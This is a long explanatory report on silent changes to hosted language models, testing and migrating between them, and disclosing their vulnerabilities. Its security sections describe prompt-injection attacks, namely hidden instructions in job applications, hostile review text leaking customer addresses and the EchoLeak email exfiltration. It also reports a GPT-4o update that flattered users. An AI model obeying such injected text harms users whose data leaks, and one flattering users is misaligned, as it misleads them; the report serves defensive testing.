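In 2023, amid complaints that OpenAI's models were getting worse, the company's Logan Kilpatrick wrote that the API does not change without OpenAI telling customers, and that "the models are static there". The developer Willison (2023), who recorded the statement, pointed out that it did not mention ChatGPT.

Microsoft promises fixed weights and a fixed API for generally available models on Foundry, and says that security patches to the software running them "don't affect outputs". It makes no such promise for previews. The statement about outputs covers only security patches, so Microsoft could still change a safety filter or make the servers faster in a way that alters some answers.

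In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked from outside for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) run by 10 companies. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the model's most likely first words. They found 37 sudden shifts that suggested a change. None were at the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and two were at the four Microsoft Azure endpoints.

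Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 shifts, so an integrator that pays a host to run one can't count on it staying the same. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier shifts, the hosts Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks AI and xAI did not reply. The method can't distinguish a new model version from new hardware, so the shifts at Azure don't prove that Microsoft broke its promise.

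OpenAI used to offer customers a more direct signal, a code called system_fingerprint that came with each answer and identified the server configuration behind it. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) repeatedly sent the same request to six GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model names over two months and collected 69,600 of these codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. Four of the names were dated snapshots, and none of them returned any one code more than 18.8% of the time.

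The answers may not have changed as often as the codes. For the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 codes in spring 2026, but Chauvin and colleagues had detected no shift in its probabilities between June and December 2025. The periods differ, but the most likely explanation is that OpenAI spreads requests over many slightly different servers that give nearly the same answers. If so, the code varies too much to be useful for detecting real changes. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated and left it out of the newer Responses API.

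Changelogs are more readable, but a provider can give customers different advice about similar changes. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI fixed what it called a small bug in how GPT-5.4 handled images, and wrote, "No action is required." When it fixed the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, it advised customers to rerun their evaluations. The September advice is better, even if the March bug was small, because only the customer can tell whether its product depended on the old behaviour.

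A status page, where a provider reports current faults, is usually the quickest public channel, but the first notice may contain little detail. When OpenAI opened the incident *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October, it named three affected parts of the API and said it was investigating "a potential issue". It did not describe what was wrong with the model's answers or when the problem had started. Still, an integrator already getting complaints could have stopped searching its own code for the cause.

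### Three failures and when customers heard

In August 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for API customers and users of its own products. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives an unusually detailed account. From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made this error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The system also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

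Anthropic introduced the other two bugs on 25 and 26 August. One was a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other began with a mismatch in numerical precision. Parts of the system calculated the probabilities of the next piece of text with 16-bit numbers and other parts with 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which candidate was most likely, and the system could drop that candidate. Anthropic had used a workaround since December 2024. When it installed what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround, it exposed a separate fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely candidates. None of the three bugs changed the weights, so pinning a snapshot gave no protection.

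Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. The earliest entry in its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), is dated 9 September, 35 days after the first bug appeared. That entry said the bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic disclosed the 16% figure in the post-mortem, which it had published by 17 September.

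The online shop that uses Claude through Bedrock would have had less evidence of the problem. The misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, and the incident report listed only Anthropic's own services as affected. When Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, its post-mortem said the company was still rolling out the fix on Bedrock.

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a GPT-4o update that changed the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please, and it also encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced users' anger and doubts. By Sunday, OpenAI knew from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. It changed the hidden system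 prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, ChatGPT users had been given the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations of the GPT‑4o update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the company's first statement to late on 29 April, five days after the release began. OpenAI said in that statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT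 each week. It did not say what share of conversations the update had affected.

The update was to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's account mentions no fault in the API. An integrator that had pinned a dated GPT-4o snapshot should have been unaffected. One that used an alias like today's chat-latest, which follows ChatGPT, could have received the same update as ChatGPT's users. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models in future and to explain their known limitations. It also warns ChatGPT users in its help article *What to expect when models change* that subtle changes may affect their workflows. A company whose staff rely on ChatGPT for routine work may have to adapt to changes that an API customer can avoid by pinning a snapshot.

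The best documented case of 2026 concerns Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that should have discarded Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug discarded it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
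- On 16 April, it added a hidden instruction to write no more than 25 words between uses of tools. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

As in 2025, users noticed the decline before Anthropic could confirm it. Neither the company's own use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first, and the bug got through code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic had also tested the 25-word limit for weeks without finding any harm. It found the effect only when it removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

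Anthropic told customers about the lower reasoning effort when it made the change, through a message in Claude Code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic executives later blamed the complaints on changes meant to reduce delays and token use, which they said the company had listed in its public changelog. The full explanation came on 23 April, 50 days after the first change and 28 days after the bug. Some users said they had already cancelled their subscriptions.

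Anthropic could not have used the changelog to tell customers about a bug it had not yet found. A provider also cannot announce changes it never approved. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees.

Anthropic did not publish the share of Claude Code sessions affected. It said that the API, which integrators use to call the models directly, was unaffected. But the changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. An integrator using the kit could have had worse results even with a pinned model and a normally working API.

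### The dispute over how much to announce

Integrators have good reason to want notice of every change that could alter a model's answers. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change in outputs because it could affect research or a product's reliability.

Providers can keep a public log of changes for engineers to consult only when something goes wrong, even if they change their systems too often to announce everything. If each of the 223 codes that Ristea and Mavroudis saw for gpt-4.1 had marked a separate change, emailing customers about each one would have meant almost four emails a day for a single model. Anthropic admits that in August 2025 it had no clear way to connect users' complaints with its recent changes, and that it did not immediately link a surge in complaints on 29 August to the change it had made that day. With a public log, a customer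 might have suggested the connection.

The effects of small changes are also hard to predict, as OpenAI acknowledges. If providers announced only the changes they expected to cause trouble, they would not have announced the GPT-4o update, Anthropic's change of 29 August or the 25-word limit. OpenAI came to much the same view after the GPT-4o update, writing that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

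The objection is more serious for safety filters, because attackers who know what a new filter looks for can rephrase their requests to get past it. But integrators only need to know when the filter changed, which legitimate requests it might block and how to tell that a request was blocked. OpenAI already gives some of this information for its cybersecurity safeguards. It warns that a customer can lose access to a model if suspicious traffic exceeds "defined thresholds", and that requests will then return the error code cyber_policy, but it does not state the thresholds. Attackers learn little from this that they couldn't learn from a blocked request. A provider might still need to keep a filter secret for a few days while it investigates an attack, but it could log the change afterwards.

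### Version strings, graded notices and private notice

One compromise is for the provider to return a version string for the whole serving system with every answer. OpenAI tried this with system_fingerprint, but the value changed constantly and OpenAI never publicly documented exactly what it meant. A more useful string would stay the same across servers that are meant to be equivalent, change when the provider deploys new software, settings or filters, and match a dated log entry. With such a string, Anthropic's customers could have seen in August 2025 that their bad answers came from servers that were configured differently.

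Google's API already returns a field called modelVersion. After Google announced the redirect from the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the May one, the developer who asked about the redirect's status used this field to show that the March model was still handling requests. The field identifies the model but not the software around it.

Customers would have to trust the provider to report the version string honestly. Ristea and Mavroudis describe cryptographic attestation as a way to avoid this. The provider runs the model in a protected part of the hardware, which produces a signed record of the exact weights and software in use. Each answer carries a signature that the customer can check against that record, and any change to the configuration produces a different record. The method needs the provider's cooperation, special hardware and a system for managing the keys, which Ristea and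 Mavroudis say does not yet exist for AI at commercial scale. They recommend it for regulators and auditors who need proof. Most integrators only need to know when to test again, so an honestly reported version string would be enough.

With graded notices, the provider logs every change and marks what each customer has to do. Google did this well on 17 September 2026, when it released a new version of its Antigravity agent. It told customers who ran the agent in a remote sandbox and read only its output that they only had to update the agent's name. This is more useful than a general statement that no action is required, because customers can check whether the description fits them. The grade should depend on which part of the system changed, not on how much effect the provider expects. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to mark the 25-word limit as a reason to test again, even if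 it had seemed harmless.

Private notice makes most sense when a fault has affected only some customers. Anthropic calculated that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server in August 2025, so it probably had the records to contact many of them. A direct message could have listed the dates and requests an integrator needed to check, which a public post-mortem can't do for each customer. AWS would probably have had to notify customers on Bedrock, since Anthropic doesn't see their logs. But prospective buyers can't see private notices, so they couldn't judge the record of a provider that relied on them alone. It would be better to send private notices and also publish a log entry with the dates, the models and the share of requests affected.

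## Testing for changes and moving to a new model

Providers don't announce every change to their models, so an integrator needs its own tests to detect unannounced ones. It needs much the same tests to choose a replacement when a provider retires a model. The first step is to list every place where the product uses a model.

### Listing every model call

For each program that calls a model, the list should give the exact model name, whether it is a snapshot or an alias, the platform and region, the settings, the prompt, the tools the model can use and the person responsible. The online shop from the earlier examples might find that, besides its support chatbot, it has a nightly job that summarises complaints and an old script that translates product descriptions.

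Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. In 94% of these changes, developers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name directly into it. In 26%, they had to change three or more files. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, although only 40% of those late moves were clearly repairs to a broken product. The study covers public code whose developers mentioned the old model by name, so companies with dedicated staff may do better.

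Keeping model names in one configuration file makes it easier to compile the list and to switch models later. Kim also suggests that the automatic check of retirement dates block a new release when a date is close. The list should also record what each program does when a call fails. In about 8% of the moves that Kim's coders confirmed, the program had hidden the failure. For example, one application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to every request.

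### A fixed test set from real use

The test cases should come from real requests, with personal data removed. The shop would include common questions about parcels, rarer questions where a mistake is expensive (such as those about refunds), requests the chatbot should refuse, and every failure customers have reported. Each case needs a rule for what counts as a pass.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends freezing this set and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or the underlying documents change. The rerun is meant to catch new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaked data, so the new answers don't have to match the old ones word for word. If the shop changed its questions at the same time as its model, it couldn't tell which change had affected the score.

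Software can check whether an answer contains the right order number, but judging whether an explanation is correct usually takes a person or another model. Automatic graders make mistakes. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with human judgments at Verint, which sells customer-service software. On Verint's own questions, the best grader accepted about 90% of the answers that people judged correct, but also 38% of those that people judged wrong. Two off-the-shelf scores accepted 75% and 81% of the wrong answers. The paper used these error rates to correct each model's score, and reported a range instead of a single number.

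### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the shop wants to detect a fall in its pass rate from 95% to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall of that size (80% power). For a simple test that compares two separate samples, the number of cases for each version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

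Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 are standard values for the chosen significance and power. The result is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 cases per version.

The formula assumes that each version gets different cases. An integrator normally gives both versions the same cases, which removes the variation that comes from some cases being harder than others. Only the cases whose result changes then help measure the difference between versions. If the new version breaks 5 cases in every 100 and fixes none, the shop needs about 155 cases. If it breaks 7 and fixes 2, the pass rate still falls by 5 points, but the shop needs about 280. If a case's result on one version doesn't help predict its result on the other, using the same cases has no benefit and the number returns to roughly 440.

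Running each case several times reduces the number of cases needed, but ten runs of one case give less information than one run each of ten cases. If repeated results on the same case have a correlation of 0.5, 240 cases run ten times each give about as much information as 430 cases run once. The shop would write fewer cases but send 2,400 requests per version instead of 430.

### Scheduled checks and an alert threshold

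To recognise a change, the shop has to know how much its results vary when the model stays the same. Suppose it runs its 430 cases 20 times on the unchanged model, and the pass rate averages 95% with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) of 0.6 percentage points. It could set an alert at three standard deviations below the average, or 93.2%. Nightly checks would then produce about one false alarm every two years. An alert at the usual 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore it.

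A fall to 90% would set off this alert on the first night. A fall to 94% usually wouldn't, but it would show clearly in the seven-night average, so the shop should watch both. It can also track figures from live traffic that cost almost nothing to collect, such as the length of answers, the share of refusals and the number of replies its software can't read.

After an alert, the shop should first rerun the set, then check its own recent releases, and then look at the provider's status page and changelog. Dated results also give the shop evidence to send to the provider's support team.

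### Detecting a changed model from outside

A large test set is expensive to run every hour, so researchers have developed cheaper tests that only check whether a service's behavior has changed.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to the subject in 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so the test had measured a change in how the model tended to answer rather than a loss of ability. When Chen and colleagues added numbers that weren't prime, the March version scored 84% and the June version 51%. Chen and colleagues had also found that less of the June version's code ran directly,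 but Narayanan and Kapoor traced this largely to formatting marks that the June version put around the code. They were right about ability, but the change would still have broken the product of an integrator whose software ran that code. The study also wasn't evidence of unannounced change, because the two versions were openly different, as Chauvin and colleagues point out.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test that gives the same prompts to a service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether their answers differ by more than chance would produce. Of 31 services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models, 11 gave different answers from the published weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that also uses a trusted local copy, but its requests look like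 ordinary traffic, which makes it harder for a dishonest host to recognise the test and behave well during it. An integrator has no copy of a closed model such as Claude, so it has to use the service's own earlier answers as the reference.

The probability test that Chauvin and colleagues ran on 189 endpoints is much more sensitive. In the laboratory, it could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. However, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model services, returned the probabilities the test needs.

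*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model by sending it short prompts and comparing its answers over time. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model should always pick its most likely next piece of text. For a few prompts, though, two candidates are almost exactly tied, and the answer switches between them. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the answers stops appearing. To find such prompts, the researchers send many very short ones three times each. They then sample the useful ones 50 times as a reference and repeat a few of them on a schedule.

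Researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the host, Together AI, had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. In a wider search, the researchers found no usable input for their method at 22% of endpoints. The method also requires control over the temperature, which OpenAI doesn't give customers for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

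Integrators that buy through resellers also risk being sold one model under another's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that some unofficial resellers' answers were statistically distinct from those of the official models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test for this by asking a model to choose from short lists of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern over many requests identifies the model.

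A reseller is harder to catch if it substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a test of the kind Gao and colleagues use did no better than chance when 20% of requests went to a substitute. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. It corrects for settings that shift all the answers together, then counts the answers that remain unusual.

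| Test | Requests per check | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: whole answers | About 250 | Median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models | Needs a trusted reference |
| Chauvin and colleagues: probabilities | 10 in each period compared | Scores a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time | Few services return probabilities |
| Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues: near-ties | 15 | Scores a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time | Needs a low temperature and a visible first word |
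| Miao and colleagues: favourite choices | 250 | Over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four claimed models | Changed settings can also trigger it |
| *API-TAIL*: unusual answers | 200 | At least 69% detection in 13 of 16 trials with 10% of requests substituted | Needs the model's weights |

Even the strongest of these results have gaps. *API-TAIL* almost never detected one deployment of the claimed model's previous release when answers were long, and a host might choose just that kind of substitute. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, changing only the system prompt often made a genuine model look like a fake. The tests also can't measure whether the shop's chatbot has got worse at finding parcels. Most integrators can best use them as an inexpensive way to decide when to run the full test set.

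### Comparing the old model with its replacement

Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey and colleagues began with models that had passed the company's checks on privacy, licences and cost. They ruled out any that couldn't reliably produce the output format the product needs, then compared the rest on correctness, speed, style and how often they declined to answer.

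Verint dropped Amazon's Nova Lite because, on the company's own questions, the model could have been anywhere from 4.8 percentage points worse than the old one to 6.4 points better. Requiring evidence that a new model is good enough before switching makes sense while the old one still works, but an integrator close to a retirement date may have to accept more doubt. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest estimated correctness but cost more and was unavailable in several regions. Verint chose the open-weight model Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for processing files.

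The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it. Other integrators have had more trouble. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio took a couple of months to complete its first migration, and that a new procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. Tursio runs its tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats this until every test passes. It then runs a final regression test on its current workload.

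An integrator should compare results case by case as well as in total. Suppose the shop tests an upgrade on 1,000 cases, of which the old model passes 900. The upgrade fixes 70 and breaks 50, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. But 50 of the 900 tasks that the shop's customers could rely on, or one in 18, now fail. The improvement is also uncertain, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time if fixes and breaks were equally likely.

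Someone at the shop therefore has to read the 50 failures. If most are about how the model writes dates, adding a line to the prompt may fix them. If even one is a refund to the wrong customer, that could be reason enough to stay on the old model.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found this mixture of gains and losses in every comparison they made between GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran 900 public test questions 50 times on each model and counted a question as reliably worse if its pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, yet 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, so routine work probably changes less.

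Their data also show that a single run can mislead. Across all the comparisons, one randomly chosen run per question showed 175 breaks, but only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and the same runs missed more than half of the 202 reliable regressions. The shop should therefore rerun its 50 broken cases several times before studying them, and rerun its most important cases even if they passed.

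The result can also depend on the grading rule. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict grading, but by only 0.04 points when the grader ignored small differences in format. Integrators should use the strict score if their software reads the answers, but can probably use the looser score if their customers read them.

### Security tests to repeat

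A model that scores higher on ordinary tasks can still be easier to attack. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), researchers hid instructions in job applications that models were screening. The attacks succeeded 90% to 95% of the time against GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, but 39% of the time on average against the older GPT-4o mini. Adding defensive instructions to the prompt reduced these rates to about 46% and 12%.

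*INFUSE* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, found the opposite order for these two model families. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 33.8% against GPT-4o mini. The rate was lower for GPT-5.4, at 12.6%, and lower still for the small GPT-5-Nano, at 8.4%. The settings and tasks differ, so the shop cannot tell from either study how a new model will behave in its own chatbot.

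A new release can also be more resistant to one kind of attack and less resistant to another. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports this for successive releases of Claude Fable and recommends testing every version separately in each category of harm.

After any model change, an integrator should repeat at least these tests:

- **Injected instructions.** Put hostile text everywhere that outsiders' text can enter the prompt. For the shop, that includes chat messages, delivery notes and product reviews.
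- **Tool use.** Check that the model calls only the tools a task needs, with permitted values, and asks for approval where it should. A spending limit in the integrator's own code still holds after a model change, but a limit that exists only in the prompt may not.
- **Data leaks.** Try to obtain the system prompt, other customers' orders and access keys.
- **Refusals.** Test harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, since a model can look safer just by refusing more.

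Tests also need to measure how many tasks a model completes while under attack. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, but the share of tasks the model completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. The number of attempts matters too. If 100 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, and it takes about 300 attacks with no successes to lower that limit to 1%.

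### The trial, the way back and the record

Once the new model has passed these tests, the shop can send it copies of live requests without showing its answers to anyone. The shop must first switch off any of the new model's tools that change data, or it might issue the same refund twice. It can then use the new model for a small share of customers, assigning models by customer rather than by message so that no conversation switches models halfway.

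A small trial quickly reveals severe problems but not moderate ones. Suppose the shop has 2,000 chats a day, sends 5% of them to the new model, and normally passes 10% of chats to a human. It would need about three weeks to detect a rise to 12%, at the same significance and power as before. An integrator with a short notice period may have to send a larger share of chats to the new model.

Before the trial, the shop should decide what would make it return to the old model, such as a single wrong refund or a set rise in complaints, and who can make that decision. It should store each model's prompt and settings together, because a prompt adjusted for the new model may not suit the old one. The shop can go back only while the old model is still available, so the trial has to end well before the retirement date. After that date, or after an unannounced change to a hosted model, its only options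 may be to switch to a different model it has already tested or to turn off the affected feature.

The record of the decision should include the exact model names, settings and prompts, the version of the test set, the raw answers, the cases that got worse, and the name of the person who accepted them. When the model next changes, the shop can use the raw answers to check whether a failure is new.

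### Revalidation in regulated industries

A company that sells medical software in the United States may need new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 amendment to the law lets the company instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the product. The plan describes the intended changes, the method and pass marks for testing them, and their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

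Such a plan could plausibly cover a move between two named snapshots with a fixed test set. A promise to adopt whatever model the provider recommends next would probably be too vague. If the provider changed the model without notice, the new version would go into use without passing the plan's tests. The FDA's quality rules have incorporated the ISO 13485 standard since February 2026. The standard requires a manufacturer's purchasing terms to include, where applicable, a written agreement that the supplier will announce relevant changes before making them. The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic contain no general promise of this kind, so a device maker would have to negotiate one or run an open-weight model itself.

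American banks worked for 15 years under SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Supervisors expected banks to have each model validated before use by people independent of its developers, to monitor it afterwards and to validate material changes. These expectations also covered purchased models, and banks needed a contingency plan in case a supplier withdrew one. In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that excludes generative AI. A bank that uses a hosted language model still has to manage the risk under its general controls, and the older approach is still a sensible template. The independent reviewer would examine the test set, the grader's error rates and the cases that got worse, as well as the overall score.

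From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require the maker of a high-risk system to repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This assessment is the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the maker did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

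A company that makes recruitment software could therefore describe likely model upgrades, and the tests they must pass, in its first assessment. A change the provider didn't announce would be unplanned, but it would count as substantial only if it affected compliance. The company could find that out only by rerunning its tests.

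## Warning customers about a vulnerability in a hosted model or its tools

Integrators can detect model changes by testing, but their tests rarely reveal vulnerabilities that would let an attacker into the service behind the model. Outside researchers find many of these vulnerabilities and report them privately. The companies that receive the reports have to confirm the problem, work out whose product is at fault, and decide whom to warn and when.

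### Receiving and confirming a report

Suppose a researcher finds that hostile text in a product review can make an online shop's chatbot reveal another customer's address. The researcher can see whose website it is but may not know that AWS and Anthropic are also involved.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found no channel for vulnerability reports at 96 of 264 AI vendors (36%). They searched bug bounty platforms, security contact files and the vendors' own sites. They took the sample from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories, leaving out companies that only put a chatbot on their website. Among model providers, 48% had disclosure programmes that covered AI flaws, compared with 17% of other AI vendors.

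These figures describe what an outsider could find by August 2025. Some vendors run private programmes, and others accept reports of AI flaws even though their policies don't mention them. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, for example, but the company had fixed a prompt injection flaw in its coding agent. Still, the low figure for other vendors is a problem, because researchers often encounter a model through another company's product. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward relevant reports to the model provider or disclose which models they use and link to those providers' policies.

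The wording of a report can affect whether a vendor accepts it. All nine policies that listed unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it, compared with ten of the 14 that listed prompt injection and three of the 11 that listed jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The researcher would therefore do better to report that the shop's chatbot revealed a customer's address than to report "a prompt injection".

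The recipient then has to reproduce the problem, which is harder with a model than with ordinary software. If an attack works once in 20 attempts, staff who try it five times will miss it about three times in four. An attacker who tries it 45 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Five of the vendors in the study excluded some AI flaws because nobody could reproduce them reliably, which seems a poor reason when attackers can keep trying. A good report gives the exact model name, the settings, and the number of attempts and successes.

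Even a confirmed flaw may stay unfixed for some time. In *Disclosures*, the security company Mindgard's list of its own findings, vendors had accepted 132 of 156 reported vulnerabilities and confirmed fixes for 98.

### Finding the part at fault

The quickest way to locate a flaw is to change one part of the system at a time and see whether the problem remains.

| Part at fault | Typical sign | Who can fix it | What other integrators must do |
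|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The same text causes the problem when sent straight to the model on any platform | Provider, usually only in part | Limit the model's access to data and tools |
| Hosting platform | The problem appears on one platform only | Platform | Often nothing, unless data or keys were exposed |
| Client software | The problem disappears with another version of the library or tool | Provider or platform publishes an update | Install the update |
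| Integrator's product | The product gives the model data or powers it shouldn't have | Integrator | Check for the same mistake |

More than one row can apply. In the shop's case, the model followed an instruction in a review, but the shop's order lookup should also have refused to return another customer's address. The shop should fix its lookup first, because it can do so the same day and Anthropic may never make the model fully resistant to such instructions. It should still send the report on, since other integrators' chatbots may have the same weakness.

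The CVE Program's rules require a similar handover. If a supplier that assigns CVEs finds a vulnerability in a component from another such supplier, it must notify that company and let it assign the CVE first. But at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said it is difficult to match large numbers of findings to the right product or engineering team. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said customers struggle to identify which products contain a flawed component because suppliers name things inconsistently. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026), a pilot that started on 1 April is exploring how CVE records could better show the effects on such products.

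The researcher and the companies also have to agree on a publication date. If the shop corrected its lookup on Monday and the researcher published the technique on Tuesday, every other integrator with a similar chatbot would be exposed. If any customers' addresses leaked, the shop can tell those customers without describing how it happened.

### Updates for installed software

When a flaw is in software that customers install, the provider has to tell them because they need to act themselves. On 20 February 2026, Google warned of a flaw in the Python library for Vertex AI, its service for building on models. The flaw could have let an attacker run code in a customer's programming environment. The entry in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* gives a CVE number, a severity of "High" and an instruction to update to version 1.131.0 or later.

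The notice came late, 66 days after Google released the fixed version on 16 December 2025. Customers who update routinely were already safe, but those who waited for a bulletin were exposed for all that time, while attackers could look for the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Google also misleadingly described the product as an "Exclusively-Hosted-Service", a label that the CVE rules reserve for products that exist only as hosted services. An integrator that filters out flaws in hosted services to save time might have missed a bulletin that required it to act.

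A second Vertex AI bulletin from the same day is confusing in the opposite way. Google told customers they didn't need to do anything about a flaw that could have let an attacker steal or corrupt models. But it listed the affected software by version and wrote that it had applied the mitigation to version 1.133.0 and later. A customer running version 1.130.0 could reasonably wonder whether it was protected.

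Coding agents need the same kind of notice. Anthropic's advisory for CVE-2025-54795, a flaw in Claude Code, lists version 1.0.20 as the fix. Integrators have to know which versions their developers have installed and compare them with the advisories, because automatic scanners won't necessarily find every out-of-date copy. Expel checked a list of Claude vulnerabilities and found that scanning technology covered only 44% of them.

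### Central fixes for hosted services

A provider can fix a flaw in a hosted service without customers' help, so it may see no need to tell them about it. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-known example involving an AI product. Copilot can read a company's emails and documents, and a hostile email could make it disclose confidential information even if the recipient never clicked on anything.

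Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the security company Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim waited to publish its research until Microsoft had finished the fix, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said five months was a very long time for such a repair. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

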